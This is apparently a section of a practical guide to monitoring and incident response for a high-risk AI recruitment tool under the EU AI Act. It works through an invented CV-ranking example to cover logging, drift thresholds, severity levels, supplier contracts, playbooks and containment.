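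Deployers must also ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. It can be unclear who controls the data. An employer chooses the job boards on which it advertises, but the provider writes the software that imports applications from them, so each may assume that the other is checking the imports. Their contract should make one of them responsible for this check. If the provider integrated the board's service into its tool, the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires with suppliers could also require the board to announce format changes. Whether a job board counts as such a supplier is debatable, but the provider can ask for the clause either way.

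### What to log and for how long

High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their life. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems decide what to record.

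For each application, the CV-ranking tool might log the time, employer, job board, software versions, missing fields, score and rank. It might then log whether a recruiter opened the CV and what the recruiter decided. The log should distinguish three cases: the applicant reports no career break, the applicant skips the question, or the software cannot find the question in the file. If all three appear as an empty cell, an engineer who sees that empty cells have become more common cannot tell why.

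Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* reprints the rule for providers, and the rule for deployers is in Article 26(6).

Keeping logs for six months will often not be long enough. The provider could delete its logs for 1 March 2028 in early September that year, seven months before the tool's first operational audit in April 2029. But the GDPR does not allow organisations to keep personal data longer than they need them. The provider could remove names and CV text after six months, keep scores and missing-field records under a code for two years, and keep daily totals for as long as the tool is on sale. Employers would hold the key to the codes so they could still contact applicants affected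 by a fault. Coded records are still personal data, so the provider has to justify keeping them for two years. The Commission plans joint guidelines with the European Data Protection Board on how the two laws interact, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

### Signals, thresholds and actions

Every signal in the plan needs someone to supply it, a frequency, a threshold and an action. These invented entries are for the CV-ranking tool:

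| Signal | Supplied by | Frequency | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing career-break data | Provider's logs | Daily | Above 4% overall, or above 20% at any job board with at least 50 applications that day | An engineer checks the import the same day |
| Distribution of scores, by country | Provider's logs | Weekly | Population stability index above 0.1 | An analyst looks for the cause within a week |
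| Overrides by recruiters | Employers, through the tool | Monthly | Below half or above twice the employer's usual rate | The provider interviews the recruiters |
| Complaints | Employers and applicants | On arrival | One plausible report of discrimination, or three similar complaints in a month | A reviewer examines the cases within two working days |
| Blind readings of a random sample | Employers' recruiters | Monthly, assessed quarterly | Wrong rejections above 12% of qualified applicants | The provider runs a full accuracy test before the next release |
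| Interviews and hires | Employers | Quarterly | Fewer than 90 of the 120 employers reply | The provider contacts the others and checks whether they differ |

If a check suggests that applicants may have suffered harm, staff follow the incident response plan to determine how serious the matter is and who must be told.

A low override rate needs as much attention as a high one. Recruiters may override the tool less often because it has improved, or because they have stopped checking its output. AESIA also warns about metrics that improve without any change to the system, because users may have started selecting the cases it handles well.

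Accuracy figures can also mislead. AESIA suggests telling managers that "96% precision" means 96 of every 100 promotions the system recommends are correct, and that the figure does not cover employees it passed over. The greater worry with a recruitment tool is that it ranks qualified people too low, and a count of successful hires leaves those people out.

### When the right answer comes late or never

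Ground truth is the confirmed correct answer that a provider can check an output against. For the CV-ranking tool, it is whether the applicant could do the job. An employer may need months to learn this about someone it hires, and it never learns it about most applicants it rejects. Data on interview invitations is available sooner, but the tool's rankings influence who is invited.

AESIA recommends a control sample, in which staff assess some cases by the old manual method and the provider compares their decisions with the system's. For the CV-ranking tool, recruiters read 400 random applications a month to interrupt the feedback loop. These can serve as the control sample if the recruiters do not see the ranking. If 30% of those applicants are qualified, the provider can check about 120 qualified people a month. If the system wrongly rejects 9% of them, the margin of error is about 5 percentage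 points for one month's data and about 3 for a quarter's. If the true rate rose from 9% to 12%, the provider would have only about an even chance of noticing after three months. The control sample can reveal a large or lasting decline, but it is too slow to catch a data fault in its first week.

The 120 employers hold most of the other evidence, including interviews, hires and the reasons for overruling a ranking. The provider rarely needs names, so each employer can send monthly totals, which reduces both the data protection problem and the work. Some employers will still not reply, and those that do may supervise the tool more carefully than the rest, so the provider should track the response rate alongside the results. It could encourage employers to take part by sending each participant a comparison of its figures with the average.

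### The fault of 1 March 2028

On 1 March 2028, a job board renames the field in which applicants state whether they have taken a career break and why. The tool's import software still uses the old name, so it records the answer as missing. Every application still gets a score, so no error message appears. Across all job boards, the share of applications without career-break data rises from 2% to 30%, or from 800 to 12,000 of the 40,000 applications each month.

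A common measure of such a change is the population stability index (PSI). It compares how cases were spread across categories in a reference period with how they are spread now. For each category, the analyst subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. The PSI is the sum over all categories:

PSI = Σ (new − old) × ln(new / old)

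This example has two categories:

- **Missing:** (0.30 − 0.02) × ln(0.30 / 0.02) ≈ 0.76
- **Present:** (0.70 − 0.98) × ln(0.70 / 0.98) ≈ 0.09

This fault produces a total PSI of about 0.85, far above the 0.25 that analysts conventionally treat as a reason for alarm. They treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable.

The 0.25 threshold is a convention and does not correspond to a given loss of accuracy. Missing data would have to rise from 2% to about 14% before the PSI reached it. If the board had supplied only 10% of all applications, the PSI would have been about 0.18, and an alarm set at 0.25 would not have gone off even though some 3,900 more applications a month were losing their career-break data. Small samples can cause false alarms. If an analyst sorts 50 applications from one employer into ten score bands, chance alone pushes the PSI above 0.25 about one time in five.

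For a single field, the plain percentage works better than the PSI. The tool receives about 1,300 applications a day, and if 2% normally have missing data, the daily share will vary by chance between roughly 1.2% and 2.8% on most days. An alarm set at 4% would almost never go off by accident, but it would still catch the same fault at a board with little more than 2% of the traffic. Checking each board separately also makes the cause obvious, because the share of missing data jumps to 100% at the board that renamed the field. The PSI is more useful for scores and other measures with many possible values, where no single percentage captures the change.

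The provider should keep January and February 2028 as a fixed reference period and change it only by a recorded decision. If the software instead compares each month with the one before, it raises an alarm in March but not in April, when it compares one faulty month with another and gets a PSI of zero.

### Too many alarms

Suppose the provider runs 50 checks a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. Over 30 days, that gives

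50 × 0.01 × 30 = 15 false alarms a month.

If the checks are independent, at least one gives a false alarm on about 40% of days. Running the same 50 checks separately for each of the 120 employers would produce 1,800 false alarms a month. Even with 15 false alarms a month, about one alarm in 31 is real if a real fault occurs once every two months. An engineer who has just closed 20 harmless alarms may not look carefully at the next one, which could be the one caused by the renamed field.

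One remedy is to sound an alarm only when a check fails on two consecutive days. If the days are independent, false alarms fall from 15 a month to 0.15, or about one every seven months. But this delays the alarm by a day, during which the renamed field would affect roughly 370 more applications. The provider can avoid most of that harm by sounding the alarm at once for a very large change and requiring only moderate changes to last two days.

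The two-day rule does not filter out real but harmless changes. When graduates apply in June, for example, the mix of applicants differs from February's for weeks. Once the provider has a year of data, it can compare June with the previous June. Until then, an analyst has to judge whether the change is harmless. The provider can also drop checks that don't correspond to any entry in the risk register. Each remaining check should have a named person who responds to its alerts, and the provider should review any check that has produced only false alarms for several months.

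### Does drift mean lost accuracy?

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the correct outputs. The population stability index (PSI) can measure a change in inputs or scores, but it does not test whether the scores are right. A PSI of 0.85 for one field is harmless if the model gives that field no weight, and accuracy can fall while the PSI stays at zero. For example, if employers stop requiring a certificate for a job, the same kinds of people may keep applying with the same kinds of CV, but the tool will still rank those without the certificate too low. Overrides and blind readings can reveal this failure.

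After a drift alarm, the provider can estimate the effect without waiting for ground truth. For the renamed field, an engineer takes several hundred complete applications from February, blanks out the career-break answer and ranks them again. The applications are otherwise identical, so any change in rank comes from the missing answer. The fault is probably minor if nobody drops out of the part of the list that recruiters normally open, but if dozens do, the provider has evidence of harm within hours.

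Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this kind of fault. Suppose one applicant in ten has taken a career break. The renamed field then hides the explanation for about 28% of these people, or 2.8% of all applicants. Even if the tool misjudged every one of them, overall accuracy would fall by at most 2.8 percentage points, so a provider that waited for a 5-point drop would never react to the fault.

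The tests of Epic's sepsis model in four health systems give some idea of how much a system's accuracy can depend on where it is used. They compared places rather than dates, so they do not measure how fast accuracy declines over time or how often a drift alarm comes before a real loss of accuracy.

A provider can work out that figure for its own system by recording what caused each alarm and whether a follow-up test found worse rankings. It should also record failures found through complaints or blind readings when no alarm had gone off, because these don't appear in a list of alarms. After a year, the provider of the CV-ranking tool could drop the checks that never led to a finding and tighten those that raised alarms too late.

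## Writing the incident response plan

When the job board renames its field on 1 March 2028, an engineer at the company that makes the CV-ranking tool can know within a day that something is wrong. The alarm helps applicants only if somebody acts on it, so the incident response plan has to state who may switch the ranking off, how employers will manage without it and whom the company must call.

Most software companies already have a plan for cyberattacks, and they can reuse its on-call rota and logbook. Much of the rest needs rewriting, because AI systems often fail without anyone attacking them.

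### How an AI failure differs from a cyberattack

In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of them involved no attacker. The true share could be lower now, because the sample predates today's language models and companies may keep attacks quiet. But a plan that starts only when someone suspects an intruder would have missed nearly all of these incidents.

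A faulty AI system can also appear to work normally. People notice ransomware at once because it locks them out of their files, but after the job board's change, the CV-ranking tool still responds quickly and scores every application. The tool's incident response plan therefore has to start from evidence about the rankings, such as complaints, recruiters' overrides and missing data.

The renamed field hides about 37 applicants' explanations for a career break each day, or one per employer every three days. Each of these applicants may get an ordinary-looking rejection, and no recruiter sees enough cases to notice a pattern. Only the provider can count the cases across employers, so the plan should make somebody responsible for doing so.

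The cause may also lie with another company. The AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), a guide published in Japan, describes an invented case in which one company supplies a model, a second trains it further on extra data, and a third uses it. Some of the extra data have wrong labels, and the third company passes incorrect instructions to a business partner. The first company insists that its model is fine, the second has no training logs, and nobody establishes the cause.

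### What the published guides cover

The best-known guide to incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), covers policies, roles, inventories and contracts with suppliers. It leaves out step-by-step instructions because NIST found that these change too often to maintain in one document. It deals only with cybersecurity. Its definition of an incident covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", as well as violations of law or security policy. The fault of 1 March hardly fits this definition, because the job board was entitled to rename its own field.

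NIST is working on this gap. At a workshop in May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed separate recommendations for attacks on AI systems and for harm from misuse or malfunction. The second set would focus on national security and public safety, so it may offer little on unfair rankings. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, from the same workshop, Nelson (2026) was still asking which example incidents would justify new guidance. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), its planned profile on AI and cybersecurity was still a preliminary draft and had drawn more than 1,400 comments.

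The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) in November 2025 (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing*, 2025). The framework lists drift and algorithmic bias among its incident types and recommends a playbook, a short set of instructions, for each type, but all six of its sample playbooks concern attacks. Its response plan covers only language models, document-search systems built on them, and AI agents, so it leaves out a purpose-trained ranking model. Its pages on regulators mention EU rules on cybersecurity, finance and personal data but not the AI Act. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also has a playbook, for companies that want to share information about security incidents voluntarily.

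Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, written for state agencies, is the most useful model for a ranking tool. It treats inaccurate results that affect citizens as an incident, whatever the cause. Staff stop a harmful system within an hour if possible and assemble a team within four hours. They finish the investigation within 5 working days, the repair within 10 and the review within 20. However, the template names no deputies, and its severity levels are hard to apply. In one of its scenarios, a fraud-detection system wrongly flags 50 benefit applications and delays them. The template puts this at level 2, but level 1 includes significantly inaccurate automated decisions that affect benefits, so two officials could reasonably grade the same event differently.

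Staff should be able to stop one faulty component and keep the rest running, an idea the Japanese guide covers in more detail than the others. But the guide offers a concept rather than procedures. Its long-term design relies on another AI system to diagnose incidents and choose the response, so a provider shouldn't wait for that design.

No single guide is enough, but a provider can take a different part from each:

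| Part of the plan | Where to start | What the CV-ranking company must add |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and roles | NIST | Failures without an attacker, and deputies |
| Inventory | AI Safety Institute | Job boards and each employer's settings |
| Deadlines and severity | Virginia ODGA | Levels based on wrong rankings |
| Playbooks | CoSAI's six headings, from incident type to communication plan | Failures and bad data |
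| Fallback | Brennen | Named staff and their hours |

### A plan that fails over a weekend

Suppose a supplier updates the CV parser on a Friday afternoon, and the new version labels parental leave as an unexplained gap in 6% of applications. The engineer on duty notices at 8 p.m. Under the plan, "management decides on suspension", but no manager answers until 8 a.m. on Monday. In those 60 hours, the tool ranks about 3,300 applications and mislabels about 200 of them.

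On Monday the company switches off the ranking. Under the plan, "employers revert to manual review", but the largest employer moved its screening staff to other work after it bought the tool, so its recruiters keep using Friday's ranking. The company also emails a warning to its contact at each of the 120 employers. If one contact in five has changed jobs since the company compiled the list, 24 employers will not get the warning.

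An auditor who read this plan might have passed it, because it has a contact list and paragraphs on suspension and fallback. Its weaknesses appear only when someone asks who is on duty, how many hours the fallback needs, and when anyone last called the numbers on the list.

### Scope, triggers and inventory

The scope can be one sentence: "This plan applies whenever the tool produces, or may produce, wrong or discriminatory rankings, or cannot rank applications at all, whatever the cause." The scope should cover employers' use of the tool as well as the software. If there are signs of an intruder, the company runs this plan and its security plan together, with one person in charge of both, so that two teams don't give conflicting orders.

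Triggers for opening an incident include a measurement that crosses a threshold in the monitoring plan, a complaint, an audit finding and a supplier's notice. Any employee should be able to open an incident on suspicion, because checking a false alarm takes a few people an hour, while each day of delay in a real incident affects another 1,300 applications.

The inventory shows the person on duty what the system consists of. For each component, it should record the version in live use, the last version known to work, the supplier, the owner inside the company and how to stop that component alone. For each data source, it should record the format, the employers that depend on it and the location of the original files. The AI Safety Institute recommends a machine-readable list of this kind, called a software bill of materials for AI, which G7 cybersecurity officials have also outlined. The institute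 warns that such a list shows where components came from but not how the system behaves in use.

The company can test the inventory by asking the engineer on duty which employers received rankings from a particular parser version yesterday. If the engineer can't answer within ten minutes, the company can't warn the right customers.

### Who may switch the ranking off

The CV-ranking company might make its head of quality the incident lead, with the product manager and the head of engineering as deputies. The managing director signs a statement that the lead may stop the ranking for every employer without asking anyone. If neither the lead nor a deputy answers within 15 minutes, the engineer on duty has the same power. The managing director should also promise in the statement that nobody will be penalised for raising a false alarm in good faith.

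In CoSAI's sample chart of responsibilities, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the legal department advises beforehand. That order works on a weekday, but the plan should let staff at night stop the system first and tell the lawyers afterwards. Restarting the system requires more caution than stopping it, so two people should have to agree to it, including at least one who did not work on the repair.

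People who did not carry out the response should check it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This division is useful here, although the document concerns general-purpose models and does not bind this company. In the CV-ranking company, the managing director could oversee the plan, the product manager could own the risks, engineers could monitor them, and an internal auditor could check that the response worked. The code also requires companies to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing capacity. An incident lead, for example, needs access to the logs.

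Each employer's plan should name a person and a deputy who can suspend the tool for that employer's vacancies. The provider should build a button that lets them do this without calling customer support.

### Severity levels

An incident's severity level determines how fast people respond and whom they alert. Virginia's template bases the level partly on how many people's personal information reached an unauthorised system: 100 or more for level 1, 10 to 99 for level 2, and fewer than 10 for level 3. The CV-ranking company should instead count the applicants who may have dropped out of the part of the list that recruiters normally open.

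| Level | Any one of these conditions | Example | Action in the first hour | Who must know within the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Credible evidence that rankings disadvantage people because of sex, ethnic origin or another protected characteristic; 100 or more applicants may have lost their place; nobody can stop a harmful fault | The parser labels parental leave as an unexplained gap | Stop the ranking, or the faulty part if staff can isolate it; warn affected employers | Managing director, lawyer, all affected employers |
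| 2, high | 1 to 99 applicants may have lost their place; rankings may be wrong and nobody knows how many | A job board renames a field and answers disappear | Hold the affected applications; start counting | Incident lead, lawyer, affected employers |
| 3, medium | Rankings are wrong but no recruiter has seen them; the tool is down but the fallback works | An engineer catches a faulty release before employers open the new lists | Withhold the wrong rankings; repair or restore | Incident lead, plus employers if the tool is down |
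| 4, low | The fault cannot change a ranking | A monthly report shows dates in the wrong format | Record it for the next release | Product manager |

The incident lead should raise the level as soon as they suspect an incident is more serious, but lower it only when they have evidence that it is less so. The fault of 1 March starts at level 2 because nobody yet knows how much the missing answers matter. It affects 37 applicants a day, so it will pass the level 1 threshold of 100 on the third day and move to level 1, unless tests have shown by then that the rankings hardly change.

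Whatever an incident's level, the lawyer separately assesses whether the company must report it to an authority, using the Act's deadlines and its definition of a serious incident. An incident that affected one applicant could still meet that definition.

### Working without the tool

Finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. Brennen therefore recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it, stating what to do with the system in the meantime. Any fallback in the plan needs to last longer than a weekend.

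Restoring the previous version is the quickest option, but it works only if that version doesn't have the same fault. It won't fix a problem caused by a renamed field, for example, if the previous version looks for the same field name as the current one. The company can also keep collecting applications and show them without a ranking. If recruiters still open only the first 30, listing applications in order of arrival favours the earliest applicants, but a random order at least gives everyone the same chance.

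The safest fallback is for recruiters to read every application. At three minutes each, the average employer's 330 applications take about 16 hours a month, or less than four hours for a one-week outage. An employer with 5,000 applications a month needs about 58 hours a week. All 120 employers would need 2,000 hours a month, roughly 14 full-time recruiters, which the provider can't supply. Each employer should therefore write down who would read its applications, how many hours they have and which vacancies could wait. An employer without enough staff can extend application deadlines or book agency recruiters in advance.

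### Contacts and supplier terms

Employers need one telephone number and one email address for reporting faults, both staffed by a team so that reports are handled even when someone is away. A short form should ask for the vacancy, the time, an example and whether the employer has suspended use. The provider should also hold two contacts for each employer. If a fifth of contacts go out of date each year and people leave independently, the provider will be unable to reach about five of the 120 employers after a year, compared with 24 if it holds only one contact for each. It can find most of those five by sending a test message every quarter.

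For each supplier contact in the plan, the provider needs a telephone number and a legal basis, which can come from the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires with suppliers. The European Union's Omnibus added AI models by name to the list of supplies that this agreement must cover, which already included tools, services, components and processes. The list does not mention data, so it is less clear whether the requirement covers a company that sells labelled CVs. The provider should agree the same terms with that company anyway.

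Article 25(4) sets no deadlines and does not mention incidents, so the parties have to work these out themselves. For the supplier of the CV parser, a clause might read:

> The Supplier will inform the Provider within 24 hours of discovering a fault or unplanned change that could alter the Component's output, even if it does not yet know the cause. It will give 30 days' notice of planned changes and six months' notice of withdrawal, and will keep the previous version available for 180 days after each change. On request, it will supply version histories, logs and test results within two working days. It will preserve evidence of a fault until the Provider releases it, and will help the Provider respond to authorities. Each party will name an incident contact who can be reached at any hour. The Supplier will obtain matching terms from its own suppliers.

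Without the words about the cause, a supplier may wait until it has finished investigating. The 24-hour limit leaves the provider some time to meet even the Act's shortest reporting deadline. The previous version must stay available for 180 days because blind readings by recruiters can take three months or more to reveal a moderate loss of accuracy.

A large supplier may offer a small provider only its standard terms. The provider can point out that Article 25(4) binds both sides, but it should also protect itself by staying on a fixed version of the supplier's product, running a set of test CVs every day and keeping a second supplier ready. The same precautions help with free and open-source components, whose suppliers are mostly exempt from Article 25(4). The provider should also keep its own copy of such a component in case the original disappears.

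CoSAI's framework and the AI Act define "provider" differently, and contracts that borrow from the framework need to account for this. In the framework, a provider is a company that develops models or agents or hosts them for others, and a company that builds an application on someone else's model is a "consumer". Under the AI Act, the company that builds the application is usually the provider.

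### Evidence and messages to applicants

Repairs can destroy evidence, so before anyone restores an earlier version or changes a setting, staff should save the live software, its settings, the affected inputs and the original outputs. CoSAI points out that a language model may not give the same answer twice, so staff can't rely on running it again to recover the original output. The company should also pause automatic deletion of the relevant logs and record who opens or copies the evidence.

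Saving evidence should not delay the switch-off. It rarely needs to for the CV-ranking tool, because stopping the ranking leaves the model and logs intact. Brennen says every AI incident policy should address whether to watch a fault or step in. When real applicants are in the queue, engineers should stop the ranking and study the fault on a copy of the system. Article 73(6) requires the provider to inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause of a serious incident.

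The provider usually has no direct relationship with applicants, so employers have to write to them. Virginia ODGA gives agencies 48 hours to notify people when inaccurate AI-generated information about them has affected a decision, and its template includes a ready-made letter. The CV-ranking company can prepare a shorter one in the languages of all three Member States:

> Between 1 and 3 March, a software fault may have affected the ranking of your application. The software did not read your answer about a career break. A recruiter will now read your full application, and we will write to you by [date]. If you have questions, you can contact [name and telephone number].

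An employer should send this letter only if a recruiter will read the application. If it has already filled the job, it should say so in the letter and explain what it can still offer.

### Four playbooks

The person named in the last column may take the first steps without waiting for the incident lead, who can still decide to stop the whole ranking.

| What went wrong | First signs | First hour | Who decides |
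|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails after an update | Scores or overrides shift soon after a release; several employers report the same kind of odd ranking | Block further releases. Save the live version. Rank the same test CVs with the old and new versions. If the new one is worse, restore the old one. List every vacancy ranked since the release | Head of engineering |
| Input data are bad | A field is suddenly empty or has new values; one job board or employer stands out | Hold applications from that source in a queue. Keep the original files. Rank a sample with and without the affected field. Warn the employers concerned | Engineer on duty |
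| Training data are contaminated | The same errors persist through several releases; they cluster around one group, employer or phrase; a data supplier reports wrong labels | Stop retraining. Copy and lock the data, labels and access records. Find the last version trained before the suspect data arrived. Ask the security team to check who changed the data | Head of quality |
| A third-party model changes or disappears | The daily test CVs give new results although the company changed nothing; error messages increase; the supplier announces an end date | Save the new outputs. Return to the fixed version or the second supplier, or turn off the function. Call the supplier's incident contact | Product manager |

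Contaminated training data are the hardest case, because restoring last month's version may not help. If a batch of wrong labels arrived in January and the company notices in July, every monthly version since then has been trained on them. The company needs to restore the December version and show that it still works on July's applications. It can only go back as far as the oldest version it has kept, so a year is a sensible minimum for keeping old versions of this tool.

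The first hour of the response is the same whether someone contaminated the data by mistake or on purpose. CoSAI's sample playbook for tampered training data begins with an automated search for unusual labels, which also finds honest mistakes, and a person then confirms the result. Staff should copy the suspect data before they delete anything, because without a copy nobody can tell later whether the contamination was deliberate.

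The fourth playbook applies to the CV parser today, and would apply to a language model if the company added one to write summaries. Employers can manage without summaries for a week, so the product manager can switch them off at once. There is no ranking without the parser, so employers go straight to the fallback if the parser is unavailable.

### A two-hour exercise

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident while a facilitator reveals new facts. In-Q-Tel runs 60-minute versions. A two-hour exercise leaves time to test some steps in practice, which matters because people readily say they would switch a system off even when they don't know how.

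The exercise below involves the incident lead, both deputies, an engineer, the lawyer, customer support and two employers. The facilitator warns the supplier beforehand that a test call will come that week.

| Minute | What the facilitator reveals | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is Friday, 5.40 p.m. An employer reports that three applicants who took parental leave are near the bottom of a list | Within 10 minutes, somebody opens an incident at level 1 or 2 |
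| 15 | The incident lead is on a flight | A deputy takes over within 5 minutes, and an engineer stops the ranking in the test environment within another 15 |
| 40 | The parser changed yesterday, and the usual contact at the supplier has left | A real call reaches the supplier's incident contact within 15 minutes |
| 60 | The largest employer says that it can't work without the ranking | The employer names the people who will read its applications for a week and shows that they have the hours |
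| 75 | An engineer wants to reinstall the old parser immediately | Staff save the evidence first and produce a list of affected vacancies from the logs |
| 90 | An applicant asks what happened | The employer has a clear, accurate reply ready within 10 minutes |
| 105 | The incident is over | Every gap has an owner and a date |

During the exercise, customer support also calls ten randomly chosen employers. Each number should reach someone who can suspend the tool. The quarterly message to every contact is a better check of the list, because all ten calls would still succeed about 11% of the time if a fifth of the numbers were wrong.

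A company fails the exercise if it can't stop the ranking or staff the fallback, even if its letter to applicants is good. It should repeat the part it failed within a month. Other failures can go on the list of actions that the internal auditor follows up.

CoSAI recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter with a different scenario each time, so the company can rehearse all four playbooks in a year. CoSAI suggests reviewing a real incident within one to two weeks of the repair, while NIST advises sharing lessons as soon as staff identify them. The company should revise the plan when it changes a supplier, enters a new country or loses someone named in the plan, and send employers the new version whenever the steps assigned to them change.

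## Containing a failure and repairing the harm

Suppose the company behind the CV-ranking tool has not yet switched on the daily check of each job board, which would have caught the renamed field on 1 March 2028. The fault runs for twelve days, until an employer complains early on Monday 13 March that a strong candidate who took parental leave is near the bottom of a list. By then the tool has ranked about 16,000 applications, at roughly 1,333 a day. About 30% of them, or 4,800, have no career-break data.

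The company can stop the tool from producing more wrong rankings within minutes. Repairing the ones it has already produced will take weeks.

### Four ways to contain a failure

The costs below assume that a recruiter needs three minutes to read an application.

| Option | Time to take effect | Harm it prevents | Harm or cost it causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters review every case, with the tool still on | Hours to days, depending on staff | Most wrong rejections, if recruiters judge each CV before they see its rank | 67 hours of reading a day across all employers |
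| Limit use, for instance by holding applications from one job board | Minutes, once an engineer knows the source | New wrong rankings from that board, but none from a source that nobody suspects yet | About 20 hours of reading a day, or a delay for those applicants |
| Roll back to the previous version | About an hour if staff have rehearsed it, a day or more if not | Faults that arrived with the latest release | Loss of the release's improvements; faults that it had fixed come back |
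| Switch off the ranking | Minutes | All new wrong rankings | 67 hours of reading a day, and rushed decisions where employers lack staff |

A rollback would not fix a renamed field. Holding one board's applications would disrupt least, but at 9 a.m. on 13 March nobody knows that the fault is limited to one board. The incident lead should therefore switch off the whole ranking first and narrow the measure later. An engineer compares the share of missing answers at each board and finds 100% at one and about 2% at the others. By 11 a.m. the ranking is back on for the other boards. The two-hour delay to about 110 applications harms nobody.

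None of the four options removes the wrong lists that recruiters already have on their screens. The company also has to hide or mark those lists and ask employers to stop using copies they have downloaded.

Switching off some systems is dangerous. Epic's first sepsis model missed many patients with sepsis in the Michigan study, but it flagged 843. Doctors would have recognised many of those 843 anyway, but perhaps not all. A hospital with a faulty model might therefore keep the alerts on and have staff check every patient until a replacement is ready. The provider and the hospital should make that choice before the first incident, because it depends on how well staff perform without the system.

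### When an employer must suspend use

Under Article 26(5), an employer can suspend use without proof of a fault if it has "reason to consider" that the system, used as instructed, may present a risk. Article 79(1) takes its definition of risk from the EU's general market surveillance law and applies it to health, safety and fundamental rights. The possible harm must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for a product of that kind. One odd ranking would rarely meet this test, but three well-qualified parents at the bottom of the same list probably would, because freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right.

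The article requires the employer to suspend "the use of that system" and does not mention suspending part of it. An employer that only holds applications from one board is therefore taking a legal risk unless it has good evidence that the rest of the tool works. Written confirmation from the provider, with the missing-data figures for each board, would be reasonable evidence. The employer can still collect applications through the tool's website, since an unranked list does not use the model.

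If the employer caused the problem by ignoring the instructions, the duty to suspend, as worded, may not apply. The employer must still stop the misuse because it breaches the duty to follow the instructions.

Article 26 contains no rule on when use may resume. The employer should ask the provider what was wrong, what has changed and how the provider tested the repair. It should then rerun the tool on a few of its own past vacancies before relying on it again, and record who decided to resume and on what evidence.

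### Correct, withdraw, disable or recall

The provider's duty has a different trigger. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider must act immediately when it has reason to consider that its system does not conform to the Act, even if nobody has been harmed. The renamed field probably triggers this duty, because Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to faults in its environment, and this tool kept scoring applicants without detecting that an answer was missing.

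The provider may choose among four measures, "as appropriate":

- **Correct:** repair the system so that it conforms. For the CV-ranking tool, this means reading the new field name and rejecting any import in which a whole field is empty.
- **Withdraw:** stop supplying the system to new customers. The Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, so on its own it would leave 120 employers using the faulty tool.
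- **Disable:** switch the system off.
- **Recall:** get the system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it there. For online software, recall and disabling come to much the same thing.

A provider can combine these measures. If the repair took three weeks, the company would disable the ranking and stop selling the tool until the repair was finished. If an engineer can isolate the fault by 11 a.m. and repair it the same day, correction is enough.

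The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers, its authorised representative and its importers, so it cannot repair the import software without telling them. Employers will not reopen the decisions they made between 1 and 12 March unless they know about the fault.

If the system presents a risk in the sense of Article 79(1), the provider must immediately investigate the causes with the employer that reported the problem, and inform the market surveillance authorities of the non-compliance and what it has done about it. This notice is separate from a serious incident report under Article 73, and a fault can require one without the other. A provider that breaches Article 20 also breaches Article 16, so the €15 million ceiling on fines applies.

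### Keeping the evidence while repairing the system

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it, which includes assessing the risk and taking corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause, the provider must first inform the authorities (Article 73(6), artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The provider has to tell the authority that an engineer plans to replace the import software, even if the authority already knows about the incident. The provider needs no permission for the change and does not have to wait for an answer. It may also send an incomplete first report, so it can give notice before it understands the cause.

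Article 20 requires immediate correction, which conflicts with this rule less than it first appears. Switching off the ranking destroys no evidence, and the rule restricts investigations, while a rollback to protect applicants is containment. In practice containment and investigation overlap, because an engineer who restores an old version will also watch whether the fault disappears. As worded, the rule applies only after the provider has reported, but a company that altered the system first and reported afterwards would struggle to justify doing so. The safe course is to follow the rule as soon as anyone suspects a serious incident.

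The company can meet both duties by taking a snapshot, a complete copy of the system as it ran during the fault:

| Part | What to copy | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model, parser, import software and supporting libraries, with version numbers | Which software produced the rankings |
| Configuration | Score thresholds, each employer's settings, access rights | Whether a setting caused or worsened the fault |
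| Data | Applications as they arrived, and the records the tool made from them | What applicants wrote and what the tool read |
| Logs | Scores, ranks, error messages, recruiters' actions, engineers' changes since the complaint | Who was affected and who changed what |

Engineers often forget to check the original applications. The imported records show only an empty cell, while the originals show that the applicant answered the question and that the board had renamed the field.

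An engineer checks that the copy is complete by running it on a separate machine and re-ranking 100 applications from 12 March. If the scores differ from those in the log, something is missing, perhaps a setting stored elsewhere. A second person then calculates a hash of the files, a short code that changes if any character changes, and sends the hash to someone outside the engineering team. The company should restrict access to the copy, which contains a lot of personal data, and set a date to review whether it still needs the copy.

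A provider cannot copy a language model that runs on a supplier's servers, so it has to save the prompts and outputs and use its contract with the supplier to have the model version involved in the failure preserved.

With the snapshot made, the notice to the authority can be short:

> At 2 p.m. today we intend to change the field name in the tool's import software. We have kept a complete copy of the system as it ran at 9.10 a.m., including its data and logs. The hash of the copy is [code]. You can reach our incident lead at [telephone number].

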